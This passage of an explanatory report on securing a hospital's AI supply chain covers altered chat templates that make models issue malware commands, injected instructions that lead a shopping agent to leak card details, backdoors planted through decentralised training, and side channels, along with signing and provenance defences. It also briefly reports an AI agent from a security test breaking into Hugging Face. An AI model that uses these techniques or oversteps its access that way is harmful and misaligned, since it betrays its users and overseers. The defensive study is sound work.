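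Defences designed to stop malicious instructions in emails and web pages mostly failed against the template attack, because the template adds its instruction to the most trusted part of the text. One defence lowered the attack's success rate on a model from 83% to 36%, but the model then failed every ordinary task. *BadTemplate* (2026) used the same kind of attack on six open and three closed models.

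Düzgün found that criminals had begun to use altered templates too. One attacker uploaded two GGUF models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software doesn't read. The attacker later changed the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command that unpacks and starts the program. A user would still have to copy and run the command. The five malicious models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, but that count may include repeat downloads, so it doesn't show how many people were affected.

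Safetensors would have rejected the hidden program, because its loader doesn't accept files with extra bytes after the weights. It would not have stopped the altered template, which could have come in a separate file.

### What each defence can do

| Defence | Code that runs on loading | Poisoned weights | Altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe format | Stops pickle attacks, but not scripts or code called by settings | No protection | No protection |
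| Isolated loading | Limits what the code can reach | No protection against wrong answers | Limits what an agent can do |
| Scanning | Finds many known attacks | Little protection | Possible, but Hugging Face's scans missed altered templates |

To guard against code that runs on loading, the hospital should use Safetensors where it can and leave `trust_remote_code` off. If a model exists only as a pickle file, staff can open it in a temporary container with no passwords, patient data or network connection, save the weights as Safetensors, and delete the container. Any malicious code would still run, but it couldn't reach sensitive data or send anything out. The hospital should also scan the original file, but use the container even if the scan finds nothing.

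None of this helps against poisoned weights. The weights of a backdoored X-ray classifier look like ordinary numbers to a scanner, and Safetensors stores them unchanged. Running the classifier in a sealed container doesn't help either, because the harm comes from a doctor believing a wrong diagnosis. The hospital has to examine how the model behaves.

Isolation helps more against altered instructions if the model is an agent. The shopping agent needed the card details and an internet connection to do its job, so the container had to allow both. But a rule that let it contact only the shop would have stopped it from sending the details anywhere else. The rule wouldn't help against a model that only gives wrong answers.

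Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so the hospital can compare it with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues warn that this comparison would flag many legitimate changes, since organisations often add their own instructions. But they counted only 3,130 different templates among 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so reviewers could plausibly read them all and then check new ones as they appear. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models, but neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers published their findings.

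## What can be read or altered while data crosses a network?

A hospital that opens only safe files still downloads them over networks that other people run. Its records, updates and chatbot questions travel over such networks too. *Transport Layer Security* (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, normally protects web traffic. It keeps data secret, detects changes made in transit and checks who is at the other end.

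### How TLS works and where it stops

A connection starts with a few messages called a *handshake*. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak*, it leads to an encrypted connection in three stages:

1. The two computers agree on which algorithms to use. The server also sends a certificate, in which a trusted organisation confirms that a certain public key belongs to that web address.
2. They use public-key mathematics to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper cannot work out.
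3. They encrypt everything that follows with this key, using a faster method.

Modern versions of TLS use authenticated encryption, so if someone on the clinic's Wi-Fi changes a single bit, the receiver rejects the message. But usually only the server has to prove its identity, so a server that should accept data only from 50 hospitals needs some form of login, such as mutual TLS, in which both sides present a certificate.

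Many pipelines send some data without this protection. Older medical devices often send readings unencrypted because their designers assumed a closed network. An intruder on that network can change a potassium reading before the hospital hashes or signs the record. Machines in a training cluster exchange gradients at every step, and operators often leave this traffic unencrypted too, because they trust everything inside the cluster and encryption can slow it down. A hijacked machine may then be able to read or alter what the others send.

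TLS encryption can also end before the data reaches its final destination. Large services often decrypt incoming traffic at a *load balancer*, a machine that distributes requests among many servers, and some employers decrypt their staff's traffic to scan it for malware. Even if the connections on both sides of such a machine are encrypted, whoever controls it can read and change everything that passes through. The receiver can detect a change only if the original sender signed the data.

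### A flaw that spread by copying

A closed network is also risky if the programs on it trust every message they receive. *Inference servers*, which run finished models and answer requests, often work across several machines that send each other messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, traced the same dangerous flaw through several widely used inference servers.

The cause was a convenience function in the Python version of ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. The function unpickles each message on arrival, which can run code contained in the message. The servers didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the right network port could take over the machine.

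Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) also lists Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve.

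Meta and Modular fixed the flaw by switching to message formats that hold only data. vLLM's developers replaced the vulnerable part of the program with a newer one. NVIDIA added an authentication code, which the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key and the receiver checks. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who steals it can still send a harmful message. In late 2025, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve had none.

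Oligo also found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. The scan detected ZeroMQ but not whether the program behind it unpickled messages, so it doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable. Oligo demonstrated the attack on two of the servers and reported no criminal use of it.

### Training on strangers' computers

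Mutual TLS and authentication codes protect against outsiders, but not against a legitimate participant who sends false numbers. This matters most when people train a large model on strangers' computers around the world. If the model is too big for one computer, they divide its layers among several. Each computer sends its intermediate results, called *activations*, to the next, and gradients then travel back through the same computers in reverse order. Engineers call this *pipeline parallelism*, where "pipeline" refers only to this relay.

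The median and Krum are poorly suited here because they compare updates to the same weights, whereas activations differ from one text to the next even when every participant is honest.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted checkers between the stages of the relay. Each checker keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average of the current messages

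If an entry's old average is 1.0 and the current messages average 1.2, the new average is 1.02. The checker uses four measures of the distance between each computer's message and the running average, and counts a violation if any distance is unusually large. It bans a computer after five violations, or at once if the deviation is extreme. A long run of normal messages reduces the count, so an honest computer can recover from a brief fault.

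They trained a language model with 600 million parameters on 128 computers, a quarter of them hostile. The table shows some of the results. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| What the hostile computers sent | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Hostile computers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 3.82 | 3.82 | None present |
| Zeros instead of activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
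| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations with subtle noise | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

A model guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens that Llama 3 models use would get a loss of 11.76, so the zeros completely destroyed the training. The checks missed some attacks on gradients, but these did much less damage. A rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability.

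The checks can also ban honest participants. In one test on a model twice as large, only 37.5% of the banned computers were hostile. The checks worked fairly well on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 176 computers, where they caught 69% of the attackers. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. All this assumes that most computers at each stage are honest, as are those holding the first and last layers, and that nobody attacks during the first 1,000 steps, when the checkers learn what is normal.

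Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attacks that disrupt training but did not test backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor while controlling only one middle stage, without access to the training data or the rest of the model. When the trigger word appeared, the share of answers that met the model's safety standards fell from 80% to 6%. The attack still succeeded in 60% of cases after the researchers gave the finished model further safety training. Nobody has shown that a running average would detect such an attacker.

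### Chips that calculate wrongly

False numbers can also appear by accident. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. TLS can't detect this, because the number is already wrong when the computer encrypts it.

ByteDance monitored 35 million GPU-hours of its own training (*GPUs* are the chips that do most of the computation). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which caused a visible failure. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Earlier figures cited in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) are similar. Google estimated one incident every week or two while training Gemini, and Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54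 days.

None of ByteDance's 18 incidents came from a network link, although people often suspect links as well. Lei and colleagues think links caused none of them because links have several layers of error correction, while a chip's arithmetic has few built-in checks.

Ma and colleagues measured the effects by running the same training on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones. In the worst case, the errors changed the gradient by 5.1% of its size in a single step. During pretraining, the loss looked the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights slowly drifted apart. After post-training on multiple-choice questions, most models from faulty machines were still about as accurate as the model from a healthy machine, and disagreed with it no more than a model trained on the same data in a different order did. But one machine's errors caused a sudden jump in loss near the end of training,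 and its model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

The damage depends on which number is wrong. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into two small language models. The most lasting harm came from errors in the numbers a model uses to pick out relevant earlier words. These errors barely changed the loss at first, so an engineer watching it would probably miss them.

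A single flipped bit can also make a gradient far too large. Computers store a number's power of two as a binary code, and a gradient of 2⁻¹⁶ has the code 01101111. If a fault turns the fourth digit into a 1, the code becomes 01111111, which stands for 2⁰, so the gradient is 65,536 times too large. Xia and colleagues reduce this danger by multiplying all the gradients by a power of two during the calculation and dividing them by the same power afterwards. If they multiply this gradient by 2¹⁶, its code is already 01111111, and flipping the same digit makes it 65,536 times too small. The gradient is effectively lost, but this does far less harm than adding a huge false one.

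### Checks for faults and tampering

The simplest software check looks for invalid values, such as infinity. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faults in a GPU and found that only 1.01% of silent errors produced such a value.

Testing chips beforehand also misses many faults. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard tests missed over 60% of such chips. Some chips fail only on particular numbers, and many faults develop with age. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared about a year later.

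A better method checks the arithmetic during training. Most of the work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and there are two ways to get the sum of each row of the result. For example:

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. We can get the same sums by adding up the rows of the second table, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying the first table by these, since 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip writes 54 instead of 50 in the result, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, which reveals the error.

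Rounding makes this harder, because the two sums may differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues could not get reliable results from such checksums. Lei and colleagues got them by adding up the numbers at higher precision and repeating any suspicious calculation. They also compared calculations that training already performs twice, and this comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. Together, their checks slowed training by 0.86%.

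These checks catch accidents better than attacks. Someone who controls the machine can change the result and the checksum together, or falsely report that a repeated calculation matched. To catch tampering, a second machine outside the attacker's control must repeat the calculation, and a trusted machine must compare the results it actually receives. Zheng and colleagues use a version of this to find faulty chips. When something looks wrong, they give two halves of the cluster the same data and compare hashes of the results at the boundaries between stages. This has resolved 40 incidents, and training usually resumes within an hour. The same comparison would expose a machine that sends false activations, unless its counterpart in the other half sends the same false ones.

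Hash comparison requires two healthy machines to produce identical bits, so engineers must fix the order of calculations and all the random choices. At ByteDance, this had no measurable effect on speed. Constantly repeating every calculation would double the cost of training, so Dolatabadi and colleagues chose a running average instead. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks that mainly caught faulty GPUs but also found software bugs that made copies of the model diverge. Poisoned training records would pass the comparison because both machines would learn from them in the same way.

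### What encrypted conversations give away

An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a message can still see its size and when it arrives. TLS adds a nearly constant number of bytes:

encrypted size = original size + constant

Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If each message is a constant 30 bytes longer than its token, messages of 35, 33 and 39 bytes contain tokens of 5, 3 and 9 letters. An eavesdropper doesn't learn the words, but the pattern of sizes and pauses may reveal the topic.

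McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested this on 28 models from major providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each version 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training. The score falls when a classifier misses these conversations or raises false alarms, and guessing would get about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the models, and the lowest result was 71%, for a model from Amazon.

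A real eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or a government, would have to find a few conversations on a target topic among many others. McDonald and Bar Or project that if there were 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering, an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations on 17 models without any false alarms.

That projection rests on a much smaller test. McDonald and Bar Or's figures fit a test set with about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total, so "no false alarms" means none among those. A single false alarm would correspond to about 4.3 in 10,000. If the attacker finds half of the target conversations, only 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.3), or about 10%, of the alarms would then be correct, which is what they project for several models. They recommend a cautious reading. They also tested only one topic and single questions, on models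 that newer ones have since replaced. However, their classifiers improved with more training data, and a long conversation might reveal more than a single answer.

They tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text of varying length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Send dummy messages at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

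GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, and sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. Adding dummy messages doesn't slow the answer, but it doubles or triples the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably enough to make the current attack impractical. A hospital that wants stronger protection could have the service send each answer in one piece, padded to a standard length, but doctors would have to wait for the whole answer.

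### Replacing the mathematics underneath

All of this assumes that the eavesdropper can't work out the secret key from the handshake. Older public-key methods rely on problems such as factoring large numbers, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. *Post-quantum* methods rely on problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve efficiently.

NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on a key is a *key encapsulation* method. The name has nothing to do with packaging files. The receiver publishes a public key, the sender uses it to produce a secret and a disguised version of that secret, and only the receiver's private key can undo the disguise. A toy version can share a single bit, with numbers that wrap around from 96 to 0:

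1. The hospital picks a private number, 3, and publishes 20 and 61. The 61 is 20 × 3 plus a small error of 1.
2. A clinic wants to share the bit 1. It picks its own private number, 2, and small errors of 1 and −1. It sends 20 × 2 + 1 = 41 and 61 × 2 − 1 + 48 = 169, which wraps around to 72. The 48, about half of 97, stands for the bit 1. For a 0, the clinic would add nothing.
3. The hospital computes 72 − 3 × 41 = −51, which wraps around to 46. This is close to 48, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the result would have been −2, which is close to 0.

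An eavesdropper could easily find the 3 by trying every number. Real keys contain hundreds of numbers, and as far as anyone knows, the small errors make it infeasible to find the private ones. Both sides repeat the procedure until they have enough bits for a key, which they use to encrypt the data.

Hospitals have a reason to switch from older encryption methods before anyone can break them. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, and medical records stay sensitive for decades.

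The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are another reason to switch. According to their joint statement, the flaws have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to publish. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

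They have not named the algorithms or said how or exactly when they found the flaws, so outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are or tell which connections are at risk. According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on *lattices*, the kind of mathematics behind the example with 20 and 61. The post-quantum standards replace older public-key methods, so the flaws are presumably in those older methods, although the statement doesn't say this.

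A method designed to withstand quantum computers can still fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting the data itself. Neither attack affected systems in use, and HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation. A hospital can guard against a similar failure by using a *hybrid* handshake, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper would have to break both to get the key.

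## What do hashes, signatures and provenance records prove?

An encrypted connection protects data only until it arrives. If a hospital receives records today and trains a model on them next year, it needs a check that will still work then and that covers every step between receipt and training.

### A hash tree over four records

If the hospital network hashes its million records as one file, anyone checking a single record has to reread all of them. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing each record separately, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the *root*, is left.

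We can follow the steps with a toy hash. To hash a record, multiply it by 37 and keep the last two digits. To hash a pair, add 3 times the left number to 7 times the right number and again keep the last two digits. The four records are potassium readings of 4.1, 5.9, 3.8 and 4.4, written without the decimal point. An attacker then lowers the 5.9 to 4.9:

| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
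| Records | 41, 59, 38, 44 | 41, **49**, 38, 44 |
| Hashes of records | 17, 83, 06, 28 | 17, **13**, 06, 28 |
| Hashes of pairs | 32, 14 | **42**, 14 |
| Root | 94 | **24** |

One altered record changes one hash at every level, including the root. Swapping two patients' readings would also change the root, because the toy hash weights the left and right numbers differently. The toy hash has only 100 possible roots, so an attacker could easily find other readings that also give a root of 94. This is infeasible with SHA-256.

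Somebody who knows only the root can check that 59 was among the records if they are also given 17 and 14. They hash 59 to get 83, combine it with 17 to get 32, and combine that with 14 to get 94, which matches the root.

Checking one record among four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. Checking one among 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion, therefore takes 30 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 960 bytes.

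The proof can reveal another patient's data, though. Potassium readings have only about 60 plausible values, so anyone who receives the hash 17 can hash every value and find that it came from 41. The hospital can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

### From one hash to a signed history

Like any other hash, the root needs a signature, and that one signature covers every record. *OpenSSF Model Signing*, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, similarly uses one signature to cover all of a model's files. The signer hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect changes to a chat template in a separate file as well as changes to the weights.

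Signers can use their own private key, but people lose keys and thieves steal them. *Sigstore*, a signing service for open-source software, lets people sign with an ordinary login instead. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets:

1. The author logs in and uploads a model as usual.
2. Kaggle confirms the author's identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that is valid only for a short time.
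3. Kaggle signs the model and stores the signature next to it.
4. Sigstore adds the event to a public log.

This is convenient, but an intruder who controlled the hub might be able to sign an altered model in the author's name. The public log doesn't prevent this, but it helps to expose it, because authors can search the log for signatures they didn't make. The log is a hash tree to which the operator can only add entries. Anyone who has kept an old root can check that the new tree still contains all the old entries unchanged. Authors have to actually search the log, though, and users have to compare roots to make sure that the operator shows everyone the same one.

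A signature on a finished model doesn't show how it was made. OpenSSF notes that nothing on a hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. Showing how a model was made requires a separate signed statement for each processing step.

*in-toto* is a framework for such statements. For example, the hospital's data office could sign a statement that it ran a certain script on records with one hash and produced records with another hash. The hospital can also set rules in advance, for example that only the data office may convert records and that conversion must come before training. Model Signing uses in-toto's statement format for the models it signs.

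*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well the record of a software build resists forgery. At level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing key. The built-in records of npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, reach level 2. SLSA is used much less often for models, and in 2025 developers were only beginning to apply it to fine-tuning.

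*C2PA content credentials* are signed records, attached to a photograph, video or other file, of its origin and edits. They first became popular in photography and journalism. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) used the C2PA format for models, but had to write their own software because existing tools supported it poorly.

By 2026, signing models had become more common than checking the signatures. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that checking signatures when a model is downloaded for use was still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that checks models before they start, but administrators have to specify each model they want it to check.

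In July 2026, an AI agent from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, which raised the question of whether it had altered files there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agent gained write access to source code, but the published software still matched its expected hashes. If authors had signed their models on their own computers, users could have checked their copies without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

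### Atlas links the records of a model's life

Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, designed Atlas to connect the signed statements from data preparation, training, testing and use. They assume that cloud companies, hubs and the producers of data or models may all be dishonest, and may work together. They trust the operator of the log, the people who check the records and the model's users. Each processing step works as follows:

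1. Atlas hashes everything that goes into the step and everything that comes out.
2. The step runs in an enclave, a protected area of the processor, which signs a record of the hashes, the program and its settings.
3. This record includes the hashes of the records for the step's inputs.
4. Atlas adds the record to an append-only log, which also holds the hashes of versions known to be good.

Suppose an attacker edits the record of a data conversion to hide that a faulty script changed the glucose values. The record's hash then no longer matches the one in the signed training record. To hide the edit, the attacker would have to replace the training record, every later record and the log entries.

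When a new step begins, a checker compares the signatures and hashes of its inputs with the log. It then confirms that earlier steps ran as expected and follows the chain back as far as the user requires.

In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. Checking time grew in proportion to the model's size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas would withstand the attackers they describe, but they report no experiments with actual attacks. The prototype's checker was also part of the software that collects the records, not an independent service. The tests therefore suggest that keeping such records is practical, but they are weak evidence that Atlas would catch a dishonest cloud company.

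Atlas doesn't address attacks by people who query the finished model, such as membership inference. It also excludes physical attacks, attempts to overload the network, and attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from signs such as timing. Its support for graphics processors was still limited, and it left federated learning and training across several machines for future work. The 50 hospitals could therefore use Atlas to train a model centrally, but not yet through federated learning.

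### Sentry checks models and data on the graphics processor

A check at download doesn't detect later changes to the copy on the hospital's disk. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) instead checks the model or dataset once it is in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Gan and Ghodsi assume that an attacker may have altered the files on the hub, on the network or on the user's disk, but they trust the people who sign and check the files and the service that links keys to identities. Sentry doesn't protect against changes made after the check.

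Ordinary hashing processes a file from start to finish, but a GPU can hash thousands of blocks of a hash tree at once. Sentry uses 8,192-byte blocks. The layers of a loaded model are scattered across the GPU's memory, and copying them into one place would double the memory needed. The best version of Sentry reads them where they are, which takes 54 extra megabytes instead of 8,600 for a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

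Datasets need a different method because training software shuffles the records, and a hash tree gives a different root when the order changes. Sentry uses a *lattice hash*, which adds up the hashes of the records. In the toy example, 17 + 83 + 6 + 28 = 134, and keeping the last two digits gives 34 in any order. Sentry keeps a separate total for each source, so each of the 50 hospitals could sign its own data before the network mixes it. Increasing the number of sources from one to 128 made the check only 15% slower.

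Adding hashes together also lets attackers search for false records whose hashes add up to the right total. A lattice hash therefore has to be much longer than an ordinary one. Sentry's is 64 bytes, twice the length of a SHA-256 hash, but that may still be too short if an attacker can choose many of the records.

The total is complete only after every record has passed through the GPU. If it is wrong, the model has already trained on the altered data, and the hospital has to throw that training away.

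Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry, running on a GPU, hashes models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. They got that result on their largest model with SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions for, Sentry was 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the same GPU. The ordinary processor hashed each model from start to finish, while Sentry used a tree, so some of the gain probably comes from the tree, which could speed up ordinary processors as well.

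Checking datasets took up 13% of the time needed to load and prepare small images, and 5% for text. On an ordinary processor, it took up 41% for images and 76% for text. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Ordinary hashing is fast enough for downloads if it is done as the data arrives. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Reading all the data again afterwards to hash it added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

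### Data that was poisoned before anyone signed it

None of these systems would stop the paid patients who recite invented symptoms, or the technician who mislabels X-rays before the hospital signs them. Atlas checks data against a hash of the "known good" version, but somebody has to decide that this version is good. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of these records as proof that a system is safe. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) concedes that subtle backdoors may require separate tests of the model's behaviour.

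The records become more useful once somebody discovers the poison. If the hospital learns in March that a technician mislabelled X-rays in January, a chain of signed records shows which models trained on that batch and which later models came from those. The hospital can then withdraw the affected models and keep the others. Without these records, it may have to retrain every model or guess which ones are affected.

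### A stolen login

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on npm. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. All 84 TanStack files had valid signatures and build records. In its analysis, SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers got them:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran their code with the project's own permissions.
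2. Their code planted malicious files in a *cache*, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. TanStack's release process loaded the planted files. These found a login token in the computer's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages through Sigstore.

The records correctly named TanStack's project and release process, so a user who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the packages. The short lifetime of Sigstore's certificates did not stop the attackers, because they needed very little time.

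According to SLSA, npm's records reach only its level 2, although some reports said that the packages met level 3. SLSA also says that a true level 3 service would have blocked the attack. It has an interest in defending its own system, but the attack did depend on a shared cache and a token that the build could access, both of which level 3 forbids. SLSA admits that its levels don't show whether the code that ran was the code the developers intended.

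The clearest warning sign, which didn't depend on signatures, was that new packages appeared even though both release runs had failed. According to SLSA, an alarm for this could have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent party could also rebuild the package from the same source code and compare the two, since a clean build would differ from the malicious one.

### An old version with a valid signature

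Suppose the first version of a pneumonia model often misses the disease in children, and the developer signs and releases a corrected one. An attacker who controls the storage server can put the old version back. Its signature is still valid, and the public log still lists it.

Kliukovkin proposes that the hospital's software check the model's name and version as well as the signature. The software could also require one exact hash, which rules out every other version. Somebody would then have to update the hash with each release, or the software would reject the corrected model too. A signed list of current versions with an expiry date would solve part of the problem, because an attacker couldn't keep showing the hospital last year's list. Kliukovkin's design was still under review in 2026 and left open how to ensure that a model is recent.

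The software also needs a rule for missing signatures. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so Kliukovkin's strict setting refuses to start a model if the check fails for any reason. The attacker can then keep the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A milder setting may help during a changeover, but it gives no protection because it only shows a warning and starts the model anyway.

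### A legitimate change

If someone shrinks an X-ray or compresses a model, the original signature no longer matches, even if the change is legitimate. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that someone has to hash and sign the model again after every such step.

But a new signature shows only who produced the new file. Liu and Tsai explain that a dishonest person who compresses a model can add a backdoor, and their signature on the result will still be valid.

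Repeating the compression would expose this, but that requires knowing the precision used for each table of weights as well as the missing build settings. A label such as "Q4_K_M" names a compression method but doesn't specify those precisions. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce 23 compressed versions of one small model. They could reproduce none from the labels, but reproduced all 23 exactly when they copied each table's precision from the published files.

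Many compressed models also depend on a *calibration file*, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and its values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%. These differences changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 tables. The publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file and include its hash in the signed record.

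Liu and Tsai found that a carefully targeted change to the table that turns tokens into embeddings could pass a statistical comparison, so accepting small differences would be easier but could let tampering through. Spot checks can also miss tampering. If an attacker has altered ten of a million blocks, repeating the compression for 1,000 random blocks has only a 1% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to repeat it for about 259,000 blocks.

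People can also mistakenly apply a signed test result to a model other than the one tested. A hospital might rely on a signed safety test of the full-precision model while its doctors use the compressed version, which can behave differently. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) proposes linking every signed result to the hashes of its inputs and to the setting where people will use the system. If either changes, the hospital can see that the old result may no longer apply.

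### Advice and legal duties

The data security guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, is advice. It recommends most of the tools above:

- Hash data and check it after storage and transport.
- Sign the original data, and have whoever changes it sign the new version.
- Keep a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed.
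- Save a permanently resized or cropped image as a new entry, with a note of the change.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails.

The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This would give a hospital someone to hold responsible, but a supplier can honestly certify poisoned data if nobody has discovered the poison. Similarly, the agencies say that content credentials help people judge whether a picture is authentic but can't show whether it is true.

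An append-only record can conflict with a patient's request to delete their data. The agencies accept that old material may have to be deleted. One solution is to keep only hashes in the permanent record and store the patients' data elsewhere. If the hospital adds a secret random number to the data before hashing, it can later delete both, and nobody can then work out the data from the hash.

A March 2026 guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, covers what producers and users of models should do about signing and sets out maturity levels that organisations can work towards.

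Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must have measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any other tool.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set a starting date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check which dates are in force before planning around them.

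## Can data stay protected while it is being processed?

Signed records can show what went into a training run, but they don't stop the operator of the computer from reading the patients' data during the run. Encryption protects the data on disk and on the network, but an ordinary training program has to decrypt it before learning from it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the decrypted data may then be exposed to the operating system, the *hypervisor* (the program that divides one physical machine among several customers), another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access. Users' questions to a chatbot, its answers and its weights are exposed in the same way.

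Suppose the 50 hospitals want to train their pneumonia model on a cloud company's computers without letting the company see the records.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

Data could be processed inside an *enclave*, a protected area of the processor like the one Atlas relies on. Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary training software can run inside. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is giving up SGX in favour of TDX.

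A typical exchange works like this:

1. The cloud company starts a virtual machine containing the hospitals' training program. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and blocks other software from using that memory.
2. The processor hashes the software as it loads. The result is called the *measurement*.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the new public key and a random number that the hospitals have just sent, which shows that the report isn't an old copy.
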